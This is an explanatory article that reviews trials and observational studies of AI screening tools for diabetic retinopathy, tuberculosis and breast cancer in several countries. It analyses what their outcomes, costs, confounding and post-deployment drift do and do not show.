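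Trials in tuberculosis and diabetic eye screening count people who attend a clinic, have a confirmed diagnosis or start treatment. All three can happen within weeks, so a trial of one or two thousand people may measure them. Showing that screening saves sight or lives would take a much larger and longer trial.

### Same-day eye results in Tanzania

Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues describe the plan for a randomised trial of immediate results in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2024). *The Lancet Global Health* published the findings in 2026, and the International Centre for Eye Health summarises them in *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. The trial included 2,378 people with diabetes at 24 hospitals. It recruited from March 2023 to August 2024, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening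 in Tanzania* (2023).

1. A photographer took two pictures of each eye.
2. In the AI arm, SELENA+ graded the pictures at once. A member of the screening team gave the patient the result and explained what diabetic retinopathy is, that it can destroy sight, that treatment is safe and effective, and how referral works.
3. In the standard arm, a doctor training in eye medicine graded the pictures at the referral hospital, usually two to four weeks later. Staff then phoned with the result and used the same counselling script.
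4. Graders certified in the UK assessed every picture separately, to establish who really had referable disease. They counted ungradable pictures as referable.
5. A research assistant who did not know which arm patients were in recorded who came to the central eye clinic within eight weeks of screening.

Of the people with referable disease, 35.9% in the AI arm attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard arm. Those who attended came an average of 10.9 days after screening in the AI arm and 36.9 days in the standard arm.

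The researchers planned for about 266 people with referable disease in each arm. With that many people, the plausible range for the 17.7 percentage point gap would be about 10 to 25 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Uptake in both arms was lower than the earlier programme's 42%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure covers everyone referred, while the trial counted only people with confirmed referable disease who came within eight weeks. But AI may have doubled a very low attendance rate without raising it to the region's earlier level.

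### How much of the gain came from AI?

The arms differed in how the pictures were graded, how long patients waited and whether they heard the result in person. Cleland and colleagues describe the AI grading and the face-to-face counselling as two components of one intervention, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

Better grading probably explains only a small part of the gain. SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 91.8% in the comparison of four systems on photographs from Kilimanjaro. If its sensitivity was the same in the trial, about 39% of the people it correctly flagged attended (35.9 ÷ 0.918). If people correctly flagged by the trainee doctors were just as willing to attend, the doctors would have had to miss more than half of the referable disease to bring attendance down to 18.2%. Cleland and colleagues note that graders in the region had limited training and quality control, so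 the doctors may well have missed some, but missing more than half would be surprising.

The shorter wait explains most of the difference in timing. Patients in the standard arm waited two to four weeks for a result, so those who attended came roughly 9 to 23 days after hearing it, which is not very different from the 10.9 days in the AI arm. The wait also took up part of the eight weeks in which attendance counted. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks partly to limit this bias, but some people in the standard arm may have attended after the eight weeks ended. If so, the gap in attendance would narrow with longer follow-up.

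Counselling in person also ensures that the patient gets the result. Many older and poorer people in the region have little or no access to a phone, and postal service is not widely available. The International Centre for Eye Health says the way patients received their results may partly explain the difference.

A human grader at the screening site could also have given immediate results. The Tanzanian hospitals did not have enough graders to do this, so the software was a practical way for them to offer face-to-face counselling. A city with spare graders and a fast internet connection might get much of the same benefit without AI.

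### Rwanda and the United States

A trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS came closer to isolating the effect of an immediate result, because software read the photographs in both arms. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the software judged 275 of the 827 people screened to need referral. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that staff gave a random half of the 275 an immediate result, with a colour-coded report. The others got their results by text message and phone three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs.

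Over 12 months, 51.5% of the immediate group attended, compared with 39.6% of the delayed group, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The delayed group lost only a few days of the year they had to attend, so the higher attendance in the immediate group probably came from hearing the result in person, or while the screening visit was still fresh in their minds.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the American ACCESS trial, which randomised 164 patients with diabetes aged 8 to 21. One arm had an AI eye examination during a visit to the diabetes clinic. The other arm was referred to an eye specialist and given a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered.

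All 81 patients in the AI arm completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral arm. The large gap is unsurprising because patients in the AI arm were already in the room with the camera, while those in the referral arm had to make another trip. But that trip is a real obstacle to screening, and the trial measured how many patients it stops.

Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the AI arm followed through with a visit to an eye specialist, compared with 22% of the referral arm, but these percentages cover different groups of patients. The 64% is 16 of the 25 patients whom the software had told they had eye disease. The 22% is 18 of all the patients in the referral arm, none of whom had been told anything was wrong. Among all patients randomised, 20% of the AI arm and 22% of the referral arm saw a specialist.

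AI screening therefore led to about the same number of specialist visits, but more of them went to patients with eye disease. None of the 18 patients in the referral arm who saw a specialist had eye disease. In the AI arm, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9% when compared with a specialist's review of the images, which implies that about ten of the 25 flagged patients had eye disease and 15 did not.

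| Trial | Who counts | Immediate AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | People with referable disease, according to expert graders | 35.9% attended | 18.2% attended |
| Rwanda | People flagged by the software, in both arms | 51.5% attended | 39.6% attended |
| ACCESS | Flagged patients in the AI arm, everyone in the referral arm | 64% attended | 22% attended |

Leigh and colleagues combined ACCESS, RAIDERS and four non-randomised studies, and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening (plausible range 1.18 to 3.03). The gains were largest in ACCESS and another American study, where the comparison group was all people with diabetes, referred without a screening result. Part of the gain in both studies comes from comparing people who know they have an eye problem with people who mostly do not have one. The four studies that compared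 AI screening with human grading found gains of roughly 12 to 24 percentage points. Several programmes also added phone calls, text reminders or treatment advice. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low and call for trials that separately vary the reader (AI or human), the timing and the extra support.

### Why two-thirds still did not attend

Even in the AI arm of the Tanzanian trial, 64 of every 100 people with referable disease did not reach the clinic within eight weeks. If the software's sensitivity was about 92%, it missed about eight of them, and the other 56 did not go despite getting a correct result and having a conversation about it. If people with a correct result kept attending at the same rate, software that missed no one would bring in only about three more people per 100.

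Counselling can remove some of the reasons people stay away from the hospital. Cleland and colleagues interviewed 300 patients from the earlier programme and found that those who knew retinopathy was treatable and where the hospital was were more likely to attend. The counselling script covers treatment and referral, so the people who still did not come probably faced other obstacles, such as the journey, its cost or a day's lost pay. Booking the appointment before the patient leaves, paying for transport or holding specialist clinics closer to home might help more than better software. In a Xinhua news report, the researchers also say that better screening must be accompanied by better access to specialist care.

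More referrals would put pressure on that care. SELENA+ had a specificity of 89% in a Zambian study but 73% on the photographs from Kilimanjaro. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people and 22.5% have referable disease, as the researchers expected. At the lower specificity, the software would refer about 207 people correctly and 210 wrongly. Half the eye clinic's new appointments could go to people who did not need one, although doctors would save time on grading.

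The International Centre for Eye Health says the software also misses other causes of blindness, such as glaucoma, that a human grader would notice. The Centre adds that the programme's success now depends partly on medical photographers, who have taken on the counselling.

Attendance also does not guarantee that a patient's sight is saved. The researchers planned to record who received treatment, but the trial was too small to show a difference in treatment or vision. Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the study, has nevertheless committed to using AI in eye screening in several regions. That seems reasonable for a service with few graders, provided it keeps counting how many people get treatment.

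### Same-day tuberculosis treatment in Malawi

A tuberculosis programme can screen people, confirm the diagnosis and start treatment in one building. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this approach at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. The trial, PROSPECT, ran in 2018 and 2019 and used CAD4TB version 5, now an old version of the software.

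The trial randomised 1,462 adults who had come to the clinic with a cough. One arm had usual care, in which clinic staff decided whom to test. The second had HIV testing and help getting HIV treatment. The third had the same HIV services plus a chest X-ray that the software scored, and staff did an Xpert sputum test on anyone whose X-ray scored 45 or more.

| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray |
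|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment by day 56 | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Started on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Median days to treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Confirmed but untreated tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 of 382 tested | 4 of 414 tested | 2 of 410 tested |
| Extra cost per patient | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |
| Extra cost per QALY | – | $901 | $4,620 |

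Patients in the X-ray arm started treatment at 2.9 times the rate of those in usual care (plausible range 1.04 to 7.9). The HIV-testing arm is the fairest comparison for the X-ray because both arms had the same HIV services. The rate in the X-ray arm was 1.9 times the rate in that arm (range 0.8 to 4.5), so the trial does not establish that the X-ray itself led more people to start treatment.

The trial had too few cases because tuberculosis was much rarer than expected. MacPherson and colleagues had assumed that 17% of patients would start treatment, but only 1.1% of those in usual care did. They suggest that years of HIV treatment and tuberculosis control in Blantyre had reduced the disease.

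At day 56, the X-ray and usual-care arms each had two people with untreated tuberculosis, although the X-ray arm had treated ten more people. Randomisation should have put similar numbers of cases in each arm, so the X-ray arm should have had fewer left untreated. Treated and untreated cases together came to 7 in usual care, 12 in the HIV-testing arm and 17 in the X-ray arm. The X-ray arm may have had more people with tuberculosis from the start, in which case the trial exaggerates the benefit of screening. Some cases in usual care may also have been among the patients who were not tested at day 56. MacPherson and colleagues could not explain the result and suggest it was due to chance.

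Few patients in the X-ray arm dropped out before diagnosis or treatment. Of 497 patients, 448 had an X-ray, 305 of those (68%) scored above the software's threshold, and 279 of the 305 completed a sputum test. Xpert found tuberculosis in 12, and all 12 started treatment. But because the software flagged so many people, it avoided less than a third of the sputum tests, compared with testing everyone X-rayed. MacPherson and colleagues think clinics would have tested a similar share of patients if they had followed the national guidelines.

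Adding the X-ray raised the cost of HIV testing by about $16 per patient, but the two arms gained about the same number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) over eight weeks. Using a limit of $1,200 per QALY, about three times Malawi's annual income per person, the researchers estimated an 84% chance that HIV testing alone was worth its cost and a zero chance that HIV testing with X-rays was. However, eight weeks is too short to count most of the benefit of treating tuberculosis, which includes preventing later deaths and the spread of infection.

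### Adding a blood test in Lesotho and South Africa

Sputum tests were the main cost in PROSPECT, and MacPherson and colleagues suggested that a quick second screening step might reduce the number needed. One candidate is a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises in the blood with inflammation. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, tested the idea on 20,023 adults in villages and neighbourhoods in Lesotho and South Africa. Everyone was eligible for an X-ray, with or without symptoms, and CAD4TB version 7 scored the images.

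The trial compared two sets of rules:

- **X-ray approach:** people whose score was above a threshold chosen for about 90% sensitivity had an Xpert test.
- **Combined approach:** people with very high scores went straight to Xpert. A wide middle band had a CRP test first, and went on to Xpert only if their CRP was above 5 milligrams per litre. The band started at a lower score than the X-ray approach's threshold, in the hope that CRP would pick up some cases with fairly clear X-rays.

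The numbers of tests in the table come from adding the results for the two countries.

| | X-ray approach | Combined approach |
|---|---|---|
| People needing a CRP test | 0 | 7,058 |
| People needing a sputum test | 4,491 | 2,772 |
| Cases found | 72 | 60 |
| Yield per 100 sputum tests | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Total cost | $392,695 | $449,175 |
| Cost per person screened | $20 | $22 |
| Cost per case found | $5,454 | $7,486 |

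The combined approach found more cases per sputum test but fewer cases overall. It also cost more, because it required about four CRP tests for every sputum test it avoided, and the staff and equipment for the CRP tests cost more than the avoided sputum tests would have.

Three of the 72 cases had no CRP result, so the main comparison leaves them out. Between them, the two approaches found 73 people with complete data. The X-ray approach found 69 of them and the combined approach found 60, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 23.0). The combined approach therefore failed to meet the researchers' non-inferiority margin of 10 points.

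Reither and colleagues also estimated that giving everyone an Xpert test without any X-ray would cost $6,961 per case found. The average cost per case would be higher than with the X-ray approach, but a programme with enough money might prefer to test everyone because it would find more cases, including those the X-ray approach misses.

Under the X-ray approach, the same software scored 30% of people in Lesotho high enough for a sputum test, compared with 9% in South Africa, even though the researchers set a separate threshold for each country. The two countries used different X-ray machines. Each case found cost $5,987 in Lesotho and $4,749 in South Africa.

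The campaign also missed 11,618 of the 32,083 adults in the households it visited because they were out. Men made up more than half of the adults not enrolled, but 38% of participants. If tuberculosis was as common among the absent adults as among participants, about 58 of them had it. The true number is probably higher, because tuberculosis is more common in men than in women. Visiting in the evening or at weekends might therefore find more cases than any change to the testing rules.

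### What the paired design can and cannot estimate

Reither and colleagues used a paired screen-positive design, in which everyone undergoes both screening methods and anyone who screens positive on at least one gets the confirming test. As a result, only 5,405 of the 20,023 people needed sputum tests.

| | Found by combined approach | Not found by combined approach |
|---|---|---|
| Found by X-ray approach | 56 | 13 |
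| Not found by X-ray approach | 4 | Unknown |

The two approaches' sensitivities can be compared without knowing the total number of people with tuberculosis, because that number cancels out of the ratio, as it does in a randomised trial of whom to test. The combined approach's sensitivity was 60 ÷ 69, or 0.87, times that of the X-ray approach. After adjusting for country, Reither and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.86, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 0.98.

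The design cannot give the sensitivity of either approach, because it doesn't count cases that both missed. The X-ray approach found 69 of the 73 known cases (94.5%), but if both approaches missed another 20 people, its sensitivity was 74% (69 of 93). If they missed another 50, it was 56%. With 20 more missed cases, the difference between the approaches would also shrink from 12.3 percentage points to 9.7, although the ratio of their sensitivities would stay the same.

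Of the 78 people found to have tuberculosis at enrolment, 70 (90%) were on treatment by day 56, far better than the attendance in the Tanzanian eye trial. But most of them were found by both approaches, so the trial cannot show which approach led more people into treatment. It also had no group without screening, so it cannot show how many of these people would soon have gone to a clinic by themselves, or whether the campaign reduced deaths or the spread of infection.

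### X-ray scores or questions about symptoms

Many programmes decide whom to test for tuberculosis by asking about four symptoms: cough, fever, weight loss and night sweats. PROSPECT cannot show whether software finds more disease than this rule, because everyone in it had a cough. The trial in Lesotho and South Africa is more informative because it also screened people without symptoms.

By day 56, 100 participants had confirmed tuberculosis, up from 78 at enrolment. The increase came mainly from 21 people with a "trace" result, the faintest positive on Xpert, who later tested positive again. Of the 100, 46 had none of the four symptoms.

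Of the participants, 1,545 (7.7%) had a symptom. Testing all of them would have found at least 54 cases, or 3.5 per 100 tests. The two X-ray approaches together required 5,405 tests and found nearly all of the 100 cases, or 1.9 per 100 tests. The software therefore found about half as many cases per test as the symptom rule (a lift of about 0.5), but it found up to 46 more people with tuberculosis. Each additional case required at least 84 more sputum tests, as well as the X-rays.

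The comparison somewhat favours the software. People with symptoms but low scores did not have a sputum test, so the symptom rule might have found more than 54 cases. The trial would have had to test everyone's sputum to settle this.

Some of the cases in people without symptoms are also less certain. Unlike Xpert, a culture shows whether living bacteria will grow. Laboratories cultured sputum from 48 people without symptoms who had a positive or trace Xpert result, and tuberculosis grew in 15. Cultures can miss early disease, in which there are few bacteria, but in some people Xpert may have detected DNA left over from an old infection. Treating those people would expose them to months of drugs for little benefit.

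The symptom rule sometimes requires more sputum tests than the software does. In the Ugandan community study of qXR, about two in five of the people who scored below 0.1 reported a symptom. This group of roughly 17,500 was about twice the number who scored 0.1 or more, so the software would have saved many tests. The difference may lie in who comes forward, since the Ugandan team set up tents in busy places and the team in Lesotho and South Africa went from house to house.

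Whether software saves tests thus depends on how many healthy people report symptoms. Its advantage over symptom screening in finding cases is more consistent, because symptom screening misses people who have no symptoms. Surveys suggest that this is about half of the people with confirmed tuberculosis in the community.

### WHO's recommendation

In 2021 WHO recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) as an alternative to human reading of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. Reither and colleagues still cited this as WHO's position in 2026. WHO recommends screening the general population where at least 0.5% of people have the disease, and screening high-risk groups such as people with HIV, miners, prisoners and those who live with a tuberculosis patient.

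The recommendation rests mainly on accuracy studies, in which software did at least about as well as human readers. MacPherson and colleagues wrote in the same year that the effect on patients' outcomes was unknown. PROSPECT suggests that an X-ray read by software can speed up treatment when a sputum test and drugs are available in the same clinic. The Lesotho and South Africa trial shows that teams can find people without symptoms in their own villages. Neither trial compared the software with a radiologist, so the case for replacing radiologists with software still depends on accuracy and the shortage of radiologists in the places with the most tuberculosis.

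WHO also recommends CRP as a screening test for people with HIV. The trial tested CRP only as an addition to X-rays, so it does not contradict this recommendation. But 23% of its participants had HIV, and Reither and colleagues saw no sign that the combined approach worked better for them than for the other participants.

Confirmed tuberculosis affected 0.5% of the people in the trial, which is WHO's threshold for screening the general population. Most of a campaign's cost comes from screening people who turn out to be healthy, so in a district with half as much disease, finding each case would cost roughly twice as much, or about $11,000 with the X-ray approach.

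## Observation of programmes already using the tools

The trials in Sweden, Tanzania and Malawi followed a protocol at chosen sites, and each recruited people for two years or less. A health service that adopts a tool may use it for many years, at every site, with whoever is on duty. Researchers can study the tool under these conditions by observing the programme.

Observing a large programme can reveal rare failures that a trial might miss. If software fails badly on the images of one person in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people has an 82% chance of including no such failure, while a programme that screens 460,000 people will have about 46. Long observation can also reveal changes that begin after a trial would have ended, such as when a clinic gets a new X-ray machine or readers gradually stop checking the software's work.

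The main weakness of these observational studies is that people screened with the tool may differ from people screened without it. Staff may choose when to use it, or everyone in the comparison group may have been screened in an earlier year. This leads to confounding, where another difference between the groups looks like an effect of the tool. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, but adjusting for unrecorded ones is much less reliable.

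### Fieldwork in Thai eye clinics

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes when Google began testing its eye-screening software there. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, made a first assessment and sent the photographs to an eye doctor. Some were better at the assessment than others. The software would grade the photographs on the spot.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai national programme, and the results gave good reason to try the algorithm in screening. All of the photographs were gradable, so the study could not show what would happen when a photograph was too dark or blurred to grade.

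Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched the software in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* places the fieldwork in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The team found several problems that had little to do with how well the software recognised disease:

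- Poor lighting spoiled photographs. Pupils narrow in a bright room, so less of the camera's light reaches the retina.
- The software refused to grade photographs below a set quality, and nurses had to take them again or refer the patient.
- Slow internet connections held up results while other patients waited.
- Nurses had to fit the new steps into an already busy screening day.
- The prospect of a referral to a distant hospital put some patients off.

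The last problem calls for caution about the Tanzanian trial, in which immediate results and counselling raised attendance. With an immediate result, a patient may also face the prospect of a long journey before they have agreed to anything.

The fieldwork is now old, and it did not measure how much disease the clinics found with and without the software. It is useful because it identified things to examine that few people planning an accuracy study would have thought to record, such as whether a clinic could darken a room.

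### Accurate software in a slow clinic

The software nevertheless did well in the same national programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave results and referral advice during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists set the reference standard.

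The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was about 95% for both. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. The study had no group screened without the software, so it cannot show whether the software led more patients to receive treatment.

The clinics also referred 2,412 people (31.5%) because of eye disease, poor vision or photographs that the software could not grade. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality.

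The table shows how those two rejection rates could affect a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The figures are based on the software's measured sensitivity and specificity for everyone with usable photographs, and on the assumptions that the clinic refers everyone else and that disease is equally common in both groups.

| | No one rejected | 8% rejected | 39% rejected |
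|---|---|---|---|
| People who get a result on the day | 1,000 | 920 | 610 |
| Referred because the software detected disease | 133 | 122 | 81 |
| Referred because of unusable photographs | 0 | 80 | 390 |
| People with disease among all those referred | 91 | 92 | 95 |
| Share of referrals with disease | 69% | 46% | 20% |

The software is equally accurate in all three columns. But at the highest rejection rate, eye specialists would have to see 471 people instead of 133 to find about four more cases. If those extra appointments lengthened the queue, people with serious disease would wait longer for treatment.

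Slow connections reduce the number of people screened. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes per patient, and waiting for the software adds three. In six hours the nurse would screen 45 patients instead of 72. If 10% had disease, the software would detect about four cases among the 45. Human graders with the regional specialists' lower sensitivity would detect about six cases among the 72, though their results might arrive weeks later.

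Later work in Thailand has focused more on what happens after patients receive their results. In *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues combine the software with a system for tracking referrals. With tracking, a programme could at least count the patients who do not follow up on a referral because of the distance.

### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

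Observational studies of breast screening have compared detection with and without AI on a much larger scale than the trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports one such study, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as in Sweden and Britain.

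The software came from Vara, a company that employs three of the study's authors. It tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal, meaning it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

For each mammogram, radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer.

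Letting radiologists choose a viewer caused a problem the researchers had not expected, because the normal tags appeared in the worklist before the radiologists chose. In feedback sessions, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once, and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss if everyone had marked them in the same software. As a result, 46.7% of mammograms in the control group lacked a normal tag, compared with 40.6% in the AI group.

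The researchers abandoned their original analysis plan, tested alternatives on simulated data, and chose a method called overlap weighting. It starts with a propensity score, here the probability that a mammogram would end up in the AI group, given which pair of radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. Each mammogram is then weighted in proportion to its probability of ending up in the other group.

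Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 1,000 tagged and 1,000 untagged mammograms, and uses AI for 80% of the first and 40% of the second:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 800 × 0.2 = 160 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| Not tagged | 400 × 0.6 = 240 | 600 × 0.4 = 240 |

After weighting, both groups have the same mix. Pairs who always or never used AI count for almost nothing, because they offer no comparison.

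### How much the German result depends on the adjustment

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a large rise in recalls into a slight fall. The normal tags cannot explain the high unadjusted recall rate in the AI group, because that group had more of the low-risk mammograms. Safety-net alerts led to only about two recalls per 1,000 women. The most likely explanation is that radiologists who recall many women also used AI more often.

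Some confounding may remain, because the adjustment used only two categories, tagged and not tagged, and the untagged category included everything from slightly unusual to highly suspicious mammograms. Among the untagged mammograms, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, before any weighting. Weighting by radiologist may have removed this difference, but if it did not, the AI group had more cancers to find.

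The researchers tested their method on a placebo comparison, in which AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no confounding remained, but the plausible range ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias half the size of the main result.

The outcomes of individual alerts are easier to interpret because they do not require a comparison between groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on mammograms they had judged clear and changed their assessment of 1,077. Of those women, 204 had cancer, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The researchers say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The adjusted difference of one cancer per 1,000 women implies about 260 extra cancers. A true gain somewhat below 17.6% would fit both figures and is well within the study's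 plausible range.

The tags may also have made some radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). These unadjusted counts are small and the difference could be due to chance, but relying too much on the tag would also lower the detection rate in the AI group.

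Over half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ. The detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 for in situ cancers and from 4.8 to 5.2 for invasive cancers, though the invasive increase could be due to chance. In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were invasive. PRAIM had no results on interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* cites an editorial that raised the same two concerns, short follow-up and a larger share of in situ cancers, about a Danish programme.

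### American clinics before and after AI

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and women often have one every year. The ASSURE study, by Louis and colleagues, tested software from DeepHealth at 109 sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. All the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image.

The process used AI software at two points. The radiologist first read the images with the software's marks and a rating of suspicion. If the radiologist did not recall a woman whose score was above a set threshold, a breast specialist reviewed the images. If the specialist agreed with the software, they discussed the case with the radiologist, who made the final decision. About 8% of examinations had this extra review.

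The comparison group came from the same sites before they had the software.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021 to May 2022 | August to December 2022 |
| Examinations | 370,692 | 208,891 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Women recalled | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Cancer detection rose by 21.6% (plausible range 12.9% to 31.0%). There were about six more recalls for each additional cancer detected, which compares well with the 23 recalls per cancer before AI. Detection rose by a similar proportion among Black, Hispanic and white women, and among women with dense and non-dense breasts.

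Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the gain. Women who have gone longer without a mammogram are more likely to have a detectable cancer, and the pandemic had disrupted screening schedules. Louis and colleagues adjusted for age, race, breast density and the individual radiologist, and the gain rose slightly, to 1.3 cancers per 1,000. But they did not adjust for the time since a woman's last mammogram or for the season.

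Confounding could explain the whole result only if the underlying rate of detectable cancer rose by about a fifth within a year among similar women. That seems unlikely, so AI or the extra review probably accounts for at least part of the gain. Comparing September to December 2021 with the same months of 2022 would remove any seasonal effect, and the researchers already have the data. Following similar clinics without AI over both periods would help more, because it would show changes that affected every clinic.

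The study also measured the combined effect of the software and the specialists, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Practice leaders chose the reviewers for their experience and past performance, and a second look from such people might help even with a cruder way of selecting cases.

MASAI assigned women at random even though its radiologists knew which group they were reading. Louis and colleagues say that a double-blind randomised trial was impossible because radiologists would know whether they were using the software, but that does not rule out a randomised trial with unblinded radiologists.

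All nine authors have ties to DeepHealth, seven as employees or shareholders and two as consultants. The company treats the data and code as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the analysis. DeepHealth belongs to RadNet, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows Effectiveness of Novel AI-Powered Breast Cancer Detection Workflow* (2025). The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%* quotes RadNet's chief executive on the "remarkable results", and its headline calls the study a trial, which may lead readers to assume it was randomised. These ties are a good reason to want an independent repeat, though they do not make the result wrong.

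### An X-ray upgrade that tripled recalls

PRAIM and ASSURE each estimate an average effect over a limited period, but programme managers also need to know whether their software still works after that period.

Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, a product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At the company's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of them, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. It still ranked the mammograms well, with an AUROC of 0.95. The company had not previously evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine.

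The company then set a new threshold using some of the local mammograms. When the researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each mammography machine, they saw a jump on four of the five, at different times. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to the machine's software, which the fifth machine never had. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate about tripled, from between 8% and 13% before the upgrade to between 24% and 39% after it. The human readers' recall rate hardly changed.

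Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) say in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the change in the images was barely visible to the human eye. The version they identify raised the X-ray dose for smaller breasts and offered a new way of displaying the breast's edge. Nobody knows which change affected Mia, because nobody knows exactly which image features it uses.

With separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. That was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, although Mia would also have flagged 34% of the later interval cancers. So few women had been diagnosed since the upgrade that the company needed 35 extra cancer cases to set the second threshold. A small service might not have been able to supply them.

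This was technically a study of stored data, and Mia's output affected no one. The researchers found the problem because they had several years of consecutive mammograms and split the results by month and machine. The same service later tested Mia with 10,889 women, and the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports a gain in detection.

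Similar surprises could happen in many places. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard dose and others 150%. They did not test how these differences affect AI, and some may not matter.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that companies regularly update AI products after regulators have cleared them. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying models three times, so the study's results are an average over several versions.

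### How a programme can notice a change

The recall rate is the quickest signal. Suppose a service screens 200 women a week and its software normally flags 20 of them (10%), give or take about eight. If the rate triples, the software will flag about 60, and staff should notice within a week. A rise from 10% to 12% would take about ten weeks, or 2,000 women, to distinguish clearly from chance.

A programme should also track the whole distribution of scores, separately for each machine and software version. The recall rate can stay level while scores at the low end of the scale shift, which matters if the programme uses low scores to decide which mammograms get only one human reader.

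Neither signal shows whether the software is missing more cancers. To find out, staff have to check its earlier output for women later diagnosed with cancer, including interval cancers. They would need about 80 cancers to be reasonably sure of a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, the service would have to screen about 10,000 women, which would take a year, and interval cancers take longer still to appear.

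This delay makes a downward shift in scores more dangerous than an upward one. Higher scores lead to complaints because the clinic fills with healthy women, but lower scores reduce recalls, which can look like an improvement while the software misses cancers.

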